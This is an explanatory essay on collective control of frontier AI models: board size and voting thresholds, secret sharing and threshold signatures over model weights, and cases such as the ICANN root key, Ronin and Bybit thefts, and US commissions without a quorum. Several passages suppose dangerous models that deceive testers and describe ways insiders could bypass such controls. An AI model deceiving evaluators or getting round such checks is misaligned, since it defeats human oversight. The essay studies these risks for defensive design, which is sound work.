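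Size also affects whether dissenters hold out. In 1970 the court assumed that one juror against five is in the same position as two against ten. According to Calabresi and colleagues, research that the court cited had found otherwise. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, two people resisted a majority much better than one person did, and the size of the majority made little difference.

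A dissenter is more likely to have an ally in a larger group. If 10% of the population holds a minority view, a randomly chosen group of six has an 11% chance of including at least two people who hold it, and a group of 12 has a 34% chance. An ally matters because one safety specialist on a board of nine may give way when two would not. A company can get the same benefit without doubling its board by appointing two members who are likely to share a concern.

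### Facts that members do not share

Even members who know different things may not share them. Suppose three directors all know two reassuring facts about a model, and each also knows one warning sign that the others have missed. Each director sees two reasons to release the model and one reason to wait. If they shared everything, they would see two reasons to release it and three to wait. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

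Discussion tends to favour the facts that everyone already knows. If each director has a 50% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − 0.5ᵏ,

where k is here the number of directors who know it. A fact that one director knows comes up half the time, and one that all three know comes up 87.5% of the time. On a board of nine, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, but a warning known to one director still has only a 50% chance.

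In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between candidates for student president. When the researchers divided the favourable facts about the best candidate among the members, most groups chose someone else. Li Lu and colleagues later reviewed 65 such studies and found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option when the decisive facts were divided than when everyone had all of them.

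Adding members does not solve this problem. Secrecy rules can make it worse, because a company that limits what each person may know deliberately creates hidden profiles. It would be better to have each director write down their evidence and a provisional view before the meeting. A chair who draws out the quieter members may also help. Blinder and Morgan note that, in earlier research on leadership, this seemed to matter more than the leader's intelligence.

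### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

The experiments mostly count all mistakes together, but a wrongful approval of an AI model may do far more damage than a wrongful refusal. The number of approvals required, k, determines which mistake is more common.

Suppose five directors vote independently. Each approves a safe model 80% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time.

| Approvals required | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of refusing a safe model |
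|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Requiring more approvals makes wrongful approval rarer and wrongful refusal more common. If safe and dangerous models are equally common and both errors are equally harmful, a simple majority is best. Requiring four approvals is better once a wrongful approval is more than four times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, and requiring all five is better once it is more than 64 times as harmful. If only one model in ten is dangerous, these thresholds rise to 36 and 576, because the board then reviews nine safe models for every dangerous one.

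Laboratory evidence fits the case where both errors matter equally. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven people looked at noisy displays and voted on whether each contained a signal. They did best under a simple majority and worse under stricter rules. But missing a signal on a screen does no lasting harm, so the results are no reason to release a potentially catastrophic model on a three-to-two vote.

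If members are independent, enlarging the group can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. A group using a 7-of-9 rule refuses a safe model about 26% of the time, as does a group using a 4-of-5 rule, but it approves a dangerous model only 0.03% of the time instead of 0.7%.

Most of that advantage disappears if a model can fool everyone at once. Suppose 5% of dangerous models pass the company's tests so convincingly that each director has an 80% chance of approving them. The risk of approving a dangerous model rises to 4.3% under the 4-of-5 rule and 3.7% under the 7-of-9 rule. Nearly all of that risk comes from the deceptive 5%, so better tests would reduce it much more than adding four directors would.

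These calculations also assume that directors vote the same way under every rule, but they may not. A director who knows that six colleagues must also agree may approve a doubtful model, expecting one of them to catch any mistake. If everyone reasons this way, a higher threshold provides less protection than the table suggests.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The evidence supports moving from one person to three or five. The gain appears in code-breaking and monetary policy, and it is expected from Condorcet's arithmetic if members are usually right and at least partly independent. Beyond about five, the measured gains are small. Juries of 12 have advantages over juries of six, but more in the range of people and views they include than in proven accuracy.

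This evidence comes from settings that differ from the control of a frontier AI system. Blinder and Morgan's students could see their score after every quarter and learn from it. A board might decide only once whether to release a model that can design weapons, and find out years later whether it was right. The students were also strangers of equal rank, whereas real committees often have a dominant member. Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, counted about as much as those of the rest of its rate-setting committee combined.

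Secrecy creates another difference. Jurors come from the general public, but a company can show secret test results only to people it trusts, who may have similar training and careers. Their errors will probably be more correlated than those of jurors, which lowers the value of each additional member. (Studies of company boards also compare different sizes, but they mostly measure profits or share prices.)

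An experiment could come closer to the real decision. Researchers can already train models to hide their aims, so they could give some models a concealed dangerous ability, leave others without one, and write a realistic safety file for each. They would then randomly assign qualified people to decide alone or in groups of three, five or nine. Each group member would receive some evidence the others lacked. Some groups would all consult the same AI adviser, others would consult different ones, and the rest would have none.

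Members would vote privately before and after discussion. The first votes would show how correlated their errors were, and comparing them with the second would show whether discussion had helped. Researchers could also have some groups decide by simple majority and others by a higher threshold, to see whether the threshold affects how people vote.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Reliably detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% correct takes about 900 decisions for each group size. If every group judged 20 models, that would mean 45 groups of each size, or 405 people for the groups of nine alone. It would take more people if decisions by the same group tend to be right or wrong together. The experiment would be harder still if dangerous models were as rare in it as they might be in practice. If one in 20 were dangerous, 900 decisions would include only 45 chances to make the most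 serious mistake, which is judging a dangerous model to be safe.

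## Splitting a key so that several people must agree

A rule that four of five directors must approve a release works only if someone enforces it. An engineer who can copy the model weights can ignore the vote, and so can an executive who gives that engineer orders. Cryptography can make the rule much harder to ignore. If decrypting the weights takes four of the directors' five key shares, three directors cannot decrypt them, even under orders. But a lost key share is harder to replace than a director who resigns.

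### A secret hidden on a line

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines can pass through one point.

Suppose the secret is 12. The person dividing it picks a slope at random, say 5, and draws the line y = 12 + 5x, so the secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Three people each receive a different point on the line: (1, 17), (2, 22) and (3, 27). Any two of them can recover the secret. The first and third holders, for example, calculate the slope as (27 − 17) / (3 − 1) = 5, then subtract 5 from 17 to get the height at x = 0, which is 12.

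With ordinary whole numbers, a single share reveals a little about the secret. The second holder knows that 22 equals the secret plus twice the slope, so the secret must be even. Shamir avoided this by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. With a prime of 23, far smaller than those used for real keys, the third share becomes 27 − 23 = 4, and the other two stay the same. The second holder's share now fits every possible secret from 0 to 22, each with exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 13 goes with a slope of 16, because 13 + 2 × 16 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 22. Since the slope was random, the share makes no secret more likely than another, and no amount of computing power can change that.

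To require k shares instead of two, the line becomes a curve with k − 1 random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where s is the secret. Any k points determine the curve, but k − 1 points leave every secret possible. A 3-of-5 rule, for instance, uses five points on a parabola.

The holders can also renew their shares without changing the secret, by adding a second line that passes through zero. If that line is y = 3x, the three shares become 20, 5 and 13. Combining the first holder's old share of 17 with the second holder's new share of 5 gives 6 instead of the secret. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the keys that protect online elections, describes renewing shares regularly so that a thief who collects them one at a time must start again after each renewal.

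Renewal does not stop people who kept their old shares from combining them. Two former holders with shares of 17 and 22 can still work out that the secret is 12. A company that replaces its keyholders has to either make sure the old shares are destroyed or encrypt the weights again with a new key. The new key does not protect any copies of the old encrypted file that someone has already made.

### Signing without assembling the key

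Shamir's method protects a key only until someone uses it. The holders then combine their shares on a computer, which now contains the whole key. Anyone who copies the key from that computer no longer needs the holders' agreement. The person who divided the key could also have copied it.

Threshold signatures remove both weak points. A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message and a secret key, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. In one common type, the signer computes

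z = r + c × s,

where s is the secret key, r is a random number for one use only, and c is a number that depends on the message. This formula involves only addition and multiplication, so each holder can compute part of the answer.

Take the first two shares from the example, 17 and 22. The secret equals 2 × 17 − 22 = 12. Suppose c is 3. The first holder picks 4 as a random number and computes 4 + 3 × 2 × 17 = 106, which leaves 14 after division by 23. The second picks 7 and computes 7 − 3 × 22 = −59, which is 10 more than a multiple of 23. The two parts add up to 24, which leaves 1. One person with the whole key and the random number 11 would have got the same result, since 11 + 3 × 12 = 47 also leaves 1. Neither holder has learned the key or the other's share. (Real schemes add steps that stop a dishonest holder from exploiting the random numbers.)

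The holders can also create the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. In the simplest method that Benaloh and colleagues describe, each holder chooses a secret number and publishes a public number computed from it. Multiplying the public numbers gives the joint public key. The matching secret key is the sum of the holders' secret numbers, which nobody calculates. For a k-of-n rule, each holder also splits their secret number among the others using Shamir's method.

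If this is done carelessly, one trustee can take over. In an example with small numbers, the first two trustees announce public numbers that multiply to 30. The third waits for them, chooses 210 as the joint public key because she already knows its secret, and announces 7 as her own number, since 30 × 7 = 210. The multiplication is correct, and the others believe that decryption takes all three trustees, but she can do it alone. The usual defence is to make each trustee prove that they know the secret behind their own number. Benaloh and colleagues found that one published method for election keys was open to an attack of this kind when most of the trustees are dishonest. The designers of Belenios, a voting system, had cited that method as the basis of its security, but the system was safe because they had added a proof of their own.

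### The odds of capture and lockout

Suppose each of n holders has an independent probability p that a thief or conspirator obtains their share, and an independent probability q of losing it. Capture takes at least k compromised holders, and lockout takes at least n − k + 1 lost shares. The probabilities are

capture = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

lockout = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from n − k + 1 to n.

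The table assumes that both p and q are 5%.

| Rule | Capture | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 3-of-4 | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |

With a 2-of-3 rule, theft and lockout are each about one-seventh as likely as with a single key. Requiring all three holders makes theft very unlikely but makes lockout almost three times as likely as with a single key.

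Backups reduce the risk of lockout but increase the risk of capture. Suppose that under the 3-of-3 rule each holder keeps two copies of their share in different places, and each copy independently has a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of theft. The risk of lockout falls from 14% to 0.7%, while the risk of capture rises from 0.01% to 0.09%. Backups are therefore worthwhile if lockout and capture would be comparably harmful.

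All these figures depend on the holders' risks being independent. Suppose instead that they all keep their shares on the same kind of device, and that there is a 1% chance of someone finding a flaw that opens every one. To keep the comparison fair, let each holder's total risk stay at 5%, so that about 4% remains independent. If u is the probability of the shared flaw, then

capture = u + (1 − u) × (capture from the independent risks alone).

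Devices can also share a fault that destroys keys, such as a bad software update. The next table also includes a 1% chance of this fault.

| Rule | Capture | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3-of-3 | 1.0% | 13% |
| 3-of-5 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5-of-9 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The risks under a 3-of-5 rule are now about nine times as high as before. No number of holders can bring either risk below 1%. Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 hardly changes the risk of capture, but halving the chance of a shared flaw would cut that risk to about 0.6%.

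Giving the holders different devices would help, but the devices might still depend on the same mathematics. Better algorithms cannot break Shamir's method, but most digital signatures rely on a certain calculation being too hard to do in practice. Someone who found a way to do it could compute the secret key from the public one without approaching any of the holders. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that 21 cryptographers have formed a group to advise on how to announce such discoveries, amid unconfirmed speculation about progress in AI-assisted codebreaking.

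### An election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of professional cryptographers, could not count the votes in its own election. Members voted through an online system called Helios. The three members of the election committee each held one key, and counting the votes required all three. One committee member permanently lost their key, according to the association's statement, which *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association annulled the election and decided to hold it again under a rule requiring only two of the three keys.

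According to the statement, the association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read votes or determine the outcome. A 2-of-3 rule gives up that protection. A commenter on Schneier on Security suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead, which would keep the protection against two colluding trustees and still work if two keys were lost. A 3-of-4 rule would keep it too and would need only one more trustee than the association had, but it would tolerate only one lost key.

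Benaloh and colleagues had already warned that under this kind of rule the loss of any one key would stop the count. They also describe a simple remedy for three trustees at a table. Each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so each person holds two of the three keys. Any two people then have all three keys between them, which makes it a 2-of-3 rule without additional mathematics.

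The fear of lockout can also lead organisers to quietly undo the protection. If a volunteer loses a key, people will mostly blame the organiser, which gives the organiser a strong reason to keep copies of all the keys. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, local citizens acted as trustees, each with a device that only their fingerprint would unlock. But the election administrator supplied the devices and their software, and kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys in case a device failed. Requiring several trustees therefore protected voters from almost everyone else, but not from the administrator.

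An AI company would be under more pressure to keep spare shares, because losing the key could make a very expensive model unusable. Keeping a full set in the chief executive's safe would prevent that, but it would also put one person back in control. Storing backups of different shares with separate custodians would protect against loss without giving any one person control.

### The root key of the internet

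When a computer looks up a website's address in the domain name system, digital signatures let it check that nobody has altered the answer. It checks each signature with a key that is itself verified with another key, and this chain ends at a single key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers hold a ceremony at one of the sites, where they use the root key to sign the keys for the next three months.

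For everyday use, each of several tamper-resistant devices holds a complete copy of the root key. The devices work only after three of seven "crypto officers" insert their smart cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the rulebook of the ICANN affiliate that runs the ceremonies, requires the officers to come from separate organisations outside ICANN. It also publishes the PIN, which is 11223344 for every card, so the PIN adds no protection. The cards stay in safe-deposit boxes at the site, and the officers carry the keys to the boxes.

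Secret sharing is used only for recovery. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. Losing three shares would make that impossible, though this would matter only if the working devices had also failed. If two shares disappeared without anyone noticing, all five remaining shares would be needed. IANA therefore makes every holder prove once a year that they still have their share.

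The two thresholds suit their purposes. Given the assumptions in the first table, lost cards are extremely unlikely to stop a ceremony under the 3-of-7 rule, and the 5-of-7 rule makes theft of the recovery key extremely unlikely.

In ten years of ceremonies, staff had solved every problem on the same day, until the lock on a safe at El Segundo failed on February 11, 2020. A locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill it open. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes how staff worried that the officers would have to fly home before the work was finished. Three officers, exactly the minimum, were able to stay, as one of them recounts in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). The ceremony took place about four days late.

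Two months later, the pandemic stopped most of the officers from travelling. The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on April 23. Three of the site's seven officers lived in the United States, but only two of them could attend that day. If nobody had signed new keys by July, address look-ups would have failed around the world, according to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020). The last resort was to stop signing the root and ask network operators everywhere to turn off their checks, which carried a high risk of widespread outages.

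ICANN moved the ceremony to El Segundo and sent only seven people, all staff of ICANN or its affiliate. Four officers had handed their credentials to four staff members and took part by video. The group also made nine months of signatures instead of three, so nobody had to meet again that year.

The ceremony formally met the 3-of-7 rule, but people who worked for one organisation controlled every credential in the room, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. The officers could object over the video link, an auditor supervised, and anyone could watch the live stream. Outsiders would probably have noticed misuse, but they could not have physically prevented it. Davies, who ran the operation, said that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency.

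Staff can sometimes override the officers' veto. Five absent officers should be enough to block a ceremony, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the officers' boxes if signatures are about to expire, provided they film it. It also lets them create a temporary key elsewhere if neither site is accessible.

ICANN can accept these exceptions because its main aim is to prevent anyone from using the key undetected. Davies explains that ICANN can replace the key if it discovers a break-in. An AI company cannot undo a theft by replacing its weights, because the thief's copy will keep working. The company therefore needs to prevent theft, not just detect it, so an emergency procedure that lets staff drill open the boxes would be much more dangerous there than at ICANN.

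Replacing the root key takes years. Staff generated the current one in April 2024 and published its public half in January 2025, to allow time for computers to be set up to trust it. ICANN switched to the new key on October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, although ICANN was still investigating reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

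Wessels and Arends (2026) write that ICANN originally planned to change the key every three years, but the previous change was in 2018. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, and ICANN then had to discard a key it made in 2023 because support for the devices that held it was ending.

The officers change more often than the key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists four replacements of officers between October 2024 and November 2025. It also lists plans for the next key in April 2027. Small mishaps are common. An officer who attended the April 2025 ceremony wrote for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that it was the first in two years without a departure from the script. Four officers took part, one more than required.

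A company that splits a key among five people must also replace holders, test equipment and practise for emergencies for as long as it uses the key.

### Five signatures from one company

The Ronin Network moved cryptocurrency in and out of an online game called Axie Infinity. Nine computers called validators checked each withdrawal, and at least five had to sign it (Fortune, 2022). Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that on March 23, 2022, thieves obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar.

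Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the five validators, and a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, ran the fifth. Ronin's *Community Alert* traces the problem to November 2021, when heavy traffic led the DAO to let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access. An intruder in Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain all five signatures without also breaking into the DAO.

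If nine separate organisations had run the validators, each with an independent 5% risk of a break-in, the risk of capture would have been about one in 30,000. Because one company gave access to five signatures, the risk was one in 20, or about 1,500 times as high. Revoking the DAO's permission would have reduced it only to about 1.1%, because an intruder who broke into the company would still have had four of the five signatures needed and could have got the last from any of the five other validators.

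The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025, was different because the signers themselves approved the transfer. At least three people had to sign a transfer, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). They all used the same outside service, Safe{Wallet}, to see what they were signing, and intruders had altered its interface so that a malicious transaction looked legitimate. The thieves took $1.46 billion, as Communications of the ACM reports. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the attack to one developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose computer the intruders had taken over earlier that month.

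Nobody had to steal a signer's key. Requiring more signatures would not have helped if every signer still relied on the same interface. Having one signer check the transaction on separate equipment, with software from another supplier, might have helped.

Elections have the same weakness. Benaloh and colleagues observe that trustees typically all use the same software and press the buttons they are told to. Swiss Post, which runs an online voting system for Swiss elections, reduces the risk by keeping four of its keys on four different operating systems, so a flaw in one does not expose the rest. But all the teams that manage them seem to answer to Swiss Post, so the keys are more independent technically than organisationally.

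The directors of an AI company could be misled as Bybit's signers were. If five directors approve a model after reading its test results on one dashboard, anyone who can alter that dashboard may be able to get all five signatures. At least one director should be able to get the results directly from the testers and check independently which model they tested.

### Two-person access to model weights

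AI companies already require a second person's approval for some access to weights, much as some countries require two officers to launch a nuclear missile. In 2023 Anthropic recommended two-party control for every system that companies use to develop, host or deploy frontier models. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to the weights among its safeguards. OpenAI described a similar approval system in 2024. RAND, an American research institute, describes such rules in its work on securing model weights. It also advises companies to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them.

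Requiring two approvals is much safer when few people can give them. Suppose 50 engineers can approve access, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. If any one of them could act alone, the chance that compromised engineers could approve access would be 39%. Requiring two approvals lowers it to about 9%. Keeping that requirement but cutting the list to three engineers lowers it to 0.03%, a far larger proportional reduction.

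Companies can enforce a two-person rule with ordinary access-control software, but an administrator who can edit the list of approvers or switch off the check may be able to bypass it. If a key is properly divided, an administrator can't obtain a missing share by editing a list.

Neither arrangement offers much protection against a chief executive unless some of the approvers or keyholders work outside the company.

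### What a shared key could protect in an AI system

A shared key could protect stored weights from theft. The company would encrypt every stored copy, and k holders would have to take part each time someone loaded the model onto new machines. But the machines need the decrypted weights to run the model, so anyone who fully controls a machine may be able to copy them. The weights are also unencrypted during training.

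Secure enclaves could narrow this gap. They are protected areas of a processor that isolate a calculation and encrypt its data in the computer's main memory. They can also produce a signed statement of what code they are running, so keyholders could release a key only to a machine with approved software. For elections, Benaloh and colleagues propose storing key shares in several enclaves, each of which would log every decryption for outsiders to inspect. Anyone relying on enclaves must trust the chip makers, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from them. Using chips from several manufacturers would lower the risk of a shared flaw.

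Threshold signatures could also control changes to a model. A company's servers could reject new weights, instructions or safety settings unless enough key holders had signed them. One employee could then no longer change the model's instructions alone.

The strength of this protection depends on who controls the computers that check the signatures. Organisations around the world check the root key's signatures on their own equipment, and ICANN cannot make them accept an invalid one. An AI company would run the check on its own servers, so an administrator who can remove the check does not need the signatures. Chips that load only signed software would be harder to get round, especially if an outside body had to approve any change to the check.

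For release decisions, a signature can tie an approval to one exact model. The keyholders sign a short fingerprint of the model file, which changes if anyone alters a single weight. If the testers record the same fingerprint, the directors can confirm that the model going to customers is the one that passed the tests, though not that the tests were good.

The key holders approve loading the model, but not each request made once it is running. An employee or customer with access to the running model can ask for help with a cyberattack without obtaining any shares of the key, and only the model's safeguards and the company's monitoring could stop them. Destroying the key also does not erase weights from machines that have already decrypted them.

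The holders could keep some control by giving approvals that expire. The signatures that the root key produces are valid for at most 21 days, so operators regularly need new ones. An AI company's machines could likewise stop running a model unless they received a new threshold signature every three weeks. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders could then shut the model down by refusing to sign. Signing nine months ahead, as ICANN did in 2020, would weaken this control, because whoever stored the signatures could keep the model running for that long without new approval.

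Shorter approvals give the holders tighter control but make accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose three of five holders must sign, and each has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable at each signing. If they sign every three weeks, the chance that too few holders are available at least once in a year is about 2%. If they sign daily, it is about 34%.

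## Deadlock, delay and the power to stop

If keyholders must renew their approval of a model every three weeks, the model is switched off when they fail to agree. In most institutions, whatever was already happening continues when members cannot agree, whether that is a tax, a law or an AI model serving customers.

### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A British government with a parliamentary majority is a single veto player, while an ordinary American law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and usually the president. A seven-member board is one veto player if it decides by majority, and seven if every member must agree.

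Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows. If each of n veto players independently accepts 90% of proposals, the chance that a proposal passes is 0.9ⁿ. That is 73% with three players, 48% with seven and about 0.003% with a hundred.

Giving more people a veto does not always make agreement harder, though, because people with similar views accept many of the same proposals. Suppose a company tests each new model for four weeks before release. Three directors, each with a veto, would ideally test for six, seven and eight weeks, and each accepts any change that brings the period closer to their ideal. The first accepts anything between four and eight weeks. The other two accept those periods and some longer ones, so all three can agree on any period between four and eight weeks.

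Adding a fourth director whose ideal is seven and a half weeks does not narrow the range, and neither would adding twenty more with ideals between six and eight. A director whose ideal is five weeks narrows it to between four and six. A director whose ideal is three weeks leaves no range, because that director accepts only a shorter period and the others accept only a longer one. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis therefore treats both the number of veto players and the distance between them as causes of deadlock.

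Committee members with different backgrounds are less likely to collude or make the same mistake, but if each has a veto, they are also less likely to agree.

According to Tsebelis, a veto player that decides by majority, such as a board, may be more willing to accept change when its members are divided. If some directors care most about testing and others about who gets access, several compromises might each win a majority, whereas a like-minded board would reject them all.

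### One deputy's veto

The most famous unanimity rule was in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. From the mid-17th century to the late 18th, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session by calling "I do not allow!" This *liberum veto*, or free veto, also cancelled every law the session had already passed. It rested on the idea that all nobles were equal, so a majority had no right to overrule even one of them.

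The chamber had roughly 170 deputies for much of this period. If each had an independent 1% chance of breaking up a session, 82% of sessions would have failed. Anyone who wanted to paralyse the country needed to bribe only one deputy, and could choose any of them. Foreign governments did this in the 18th century.

Historians usually credit Władysław Siciński with the first use of the liberum veto, in 1652. Some have speculated that he acted on the orders of Janusz Radziwiłł, a powerful magnate, but the historian Henryk Wisner pointed out that there is no evidence for this. Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth's decline. Others put more weight on the magnates and neighbouring powers who exploited it and might have found another way to weaken the state.

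The nobles could get round the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose assemblies decided by majority. A confederated Sejm adopted the constitution of May 3, 1791, which abolished the veto, but within five years Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what remained of the country.

Modern vetoes are also vulnerable if they obstruct too much. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions such as upper houses with an absolute veto. They found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish the most restrictive ones, unless the same parties had consistently controlled them and the other parts of government. Denmark, for example, abolished one. A safety committee that blocks every release may lose its veto in the same way, unless someone outside the company protects it.

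### Seats that nobody fills

A body can also stop working because it has too few members. Most have a quorum, a minimum number who must take part for a decision to count. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) lists 15 US federal commissions that lacked a quorum at some point between January and early October 2025. Three had lacked one since before 2025, but most lost theirs after President Trump returned to office.

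| Agency | Lost its quorum in 2025 | Immediate cause | Work that stopped | Regained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | January 27 | Removals | Making and revising rules on job discrimination | Late 2025 |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | March 28 | Removal | Deciding federal employees' appeals against dismissal | Late 2025 |
| National Labor Relations Board | March 28 | Removal | Deciding disputes over unfair labour practices and union representation | January 7, 2026 |
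| Federal Election Commission | April 30 | Resignation | Holding hearings, issuing rules and enforcing campaign finance law | Not by December 2, 2026 |

The labour board lost its quorum more than once, including on March 28, because courts twice reinstated a member whom Trump had removed (Gorman, *The NLRB and EEOC Without a Quorum*, 2025). In total, the board could not decide cases for nearly a year (Employment Law Worldview, 2026), and hundreds were waiting when it regained a quorum (Bloomberg Law, *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board*, 2026).

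Removals also left the Tennessee Valley Authority without a quorum on April 1, the US Institute of Peace on March 14, and the Inter-American Foundation and the US African Development Foundation on February 24. The Federal Service Impasses Panel lost all its members in January. The Export-Import Bank lacked a quorum from January 20, when several terms expired, until the president appointed acting members on February 28. A resignation on January 31 left the board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites without a quorum. Its officials warned that after a year it could offer the Department of Energy only non-binding advice.

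Vacancies can stop a body from correcting old decisions as well as making new ones. In May 2025 a judge ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to revise its rule on pregnant workers, but the commission could not comply because it had no quorum, according to Mondaq.

Delay can decide cases at the Federal Election Commission (FEC). In early December 2026, the commission had more than 300 cases waiting, and nearly a third were approaching the five-year limit for bringing them (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Once that limit passes, the accused has in effect won. When a political group sued the commission over its delay in handling a complaint, it replied with its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). The law remains in force, and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes, as Garrett (2025) notes in an analysis for Congress.

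The Senate was about to vote on two nominees, who would bring the commission up to four members. But it has six seats, and its most important decisions need four votes. If v of n seats are vacant and the number of votes required, k, stays the same, the smallest blocking set is

n − v − k + 1.

With all six seats full, three members can block a decision. With two vacancies, one member can, so each member of the restored commission would have something close to a Polish veto. With three vacancies, the commission can't make a decision even if all the remaining members agree.

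A vacancy is like a lost cryptographic key, except that someone has the power to fill it and may prefer not to. Bednar and Phillips point out that a president can remove members either to replace them with allies or to disable the body. Trump removed the boards of the two foundations and the Institute of Peace as part of a plan to eliminate those organisations. Whoever controls appointments can therefore block a committee without having a vote on it. A single head is easier to replace temporarily, because American law lets the president name an acting head but not acting members of most commissions.

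One remedy is to define the quorum as a majority of the members in office. This prevents deadlock but can turn a committee into a single controller. After Trump removed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration's board, the agency declared that the remaining member was a quorum. Of the 76 commissions that Bednar and Phillips studied, Congress set a fixed quorum for 28 and a majority of those in office for only four. Agencies free to write their own rules more often chose a majority of those in office.

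Some bodies compromise between the two. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally needs three of its five members to act, but if only two remain, they can continue to act for six months. The Legal Services Corporation requires a majority of the directors in office, and never fewer than four.

A board with enough members to decide a case may still be unable to do so if some of them have to withdraw. FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review Process* (2026) reports that since the Merit Systems Protection Board regained its quorum, its acting chair has withdrawn from more than 100 cases and another member from about 30, many because of their earlier government jobs. The board has three seats, and two members must agree to decide an appeal, so when only two seats are filled, one withdrawal leaves the case undecided. An AI company's directors could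 face the same problem if several had invested in a rival or worked on the model under review.

When a commission lacks a quorum, its staff can usually keep using powers that the members delegated earlier. An AI company's executives would likewise continue to run and train models under existing approvals. Naming substitute members in advance and setting approvals to expire would both help.

### Nuclear weapons and the cost of delay

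Nuclear command is the best-known case of a decision that might have to be made too quickly for a committee. Its designers want weapons that always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these aims the always/never dilemma. They conflict because each lock, code and second key that prevents unauthorised use can also fail when the order is genuine. If a launch depends on ten independent steps that each work 99% of the time, it will succeed only about 90% of the time.

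The United States deals with this by requiring different numbers of people to decide on using nuclear weapons and to carry out the decision. The president alone can order their use. Advisers may object, but the president does not need their consent. Below the president, at least two people must act together at every stage that involves handling or launching a weapon.

Each squadron of land-based missiles has five launch centres with two officers in each. Both officers in a centre must turn their keys, and two centres are enough to launch. A launch therefore takes at least four officers, the full crews of two centres. Blocking one also takes at least four, one in each of four centres, so the missiles can still be launched if three crews refuse. This protects well against a rogue officer but hardly at all against a reckless president. The crews can check that an order is authentic, but they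 have little information to judge whether it is wise or lawful.

Supporters of the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons usually argue that there might not be time to get a second person's agreement. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half as long. After detection and a briefing, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. A second official might be asleep, out of contact or dead, and an enemy who knew that both had to agree might try to kill or isolate one of them. Supporters also argue that an appointed official should not be able to overrule an elected president.

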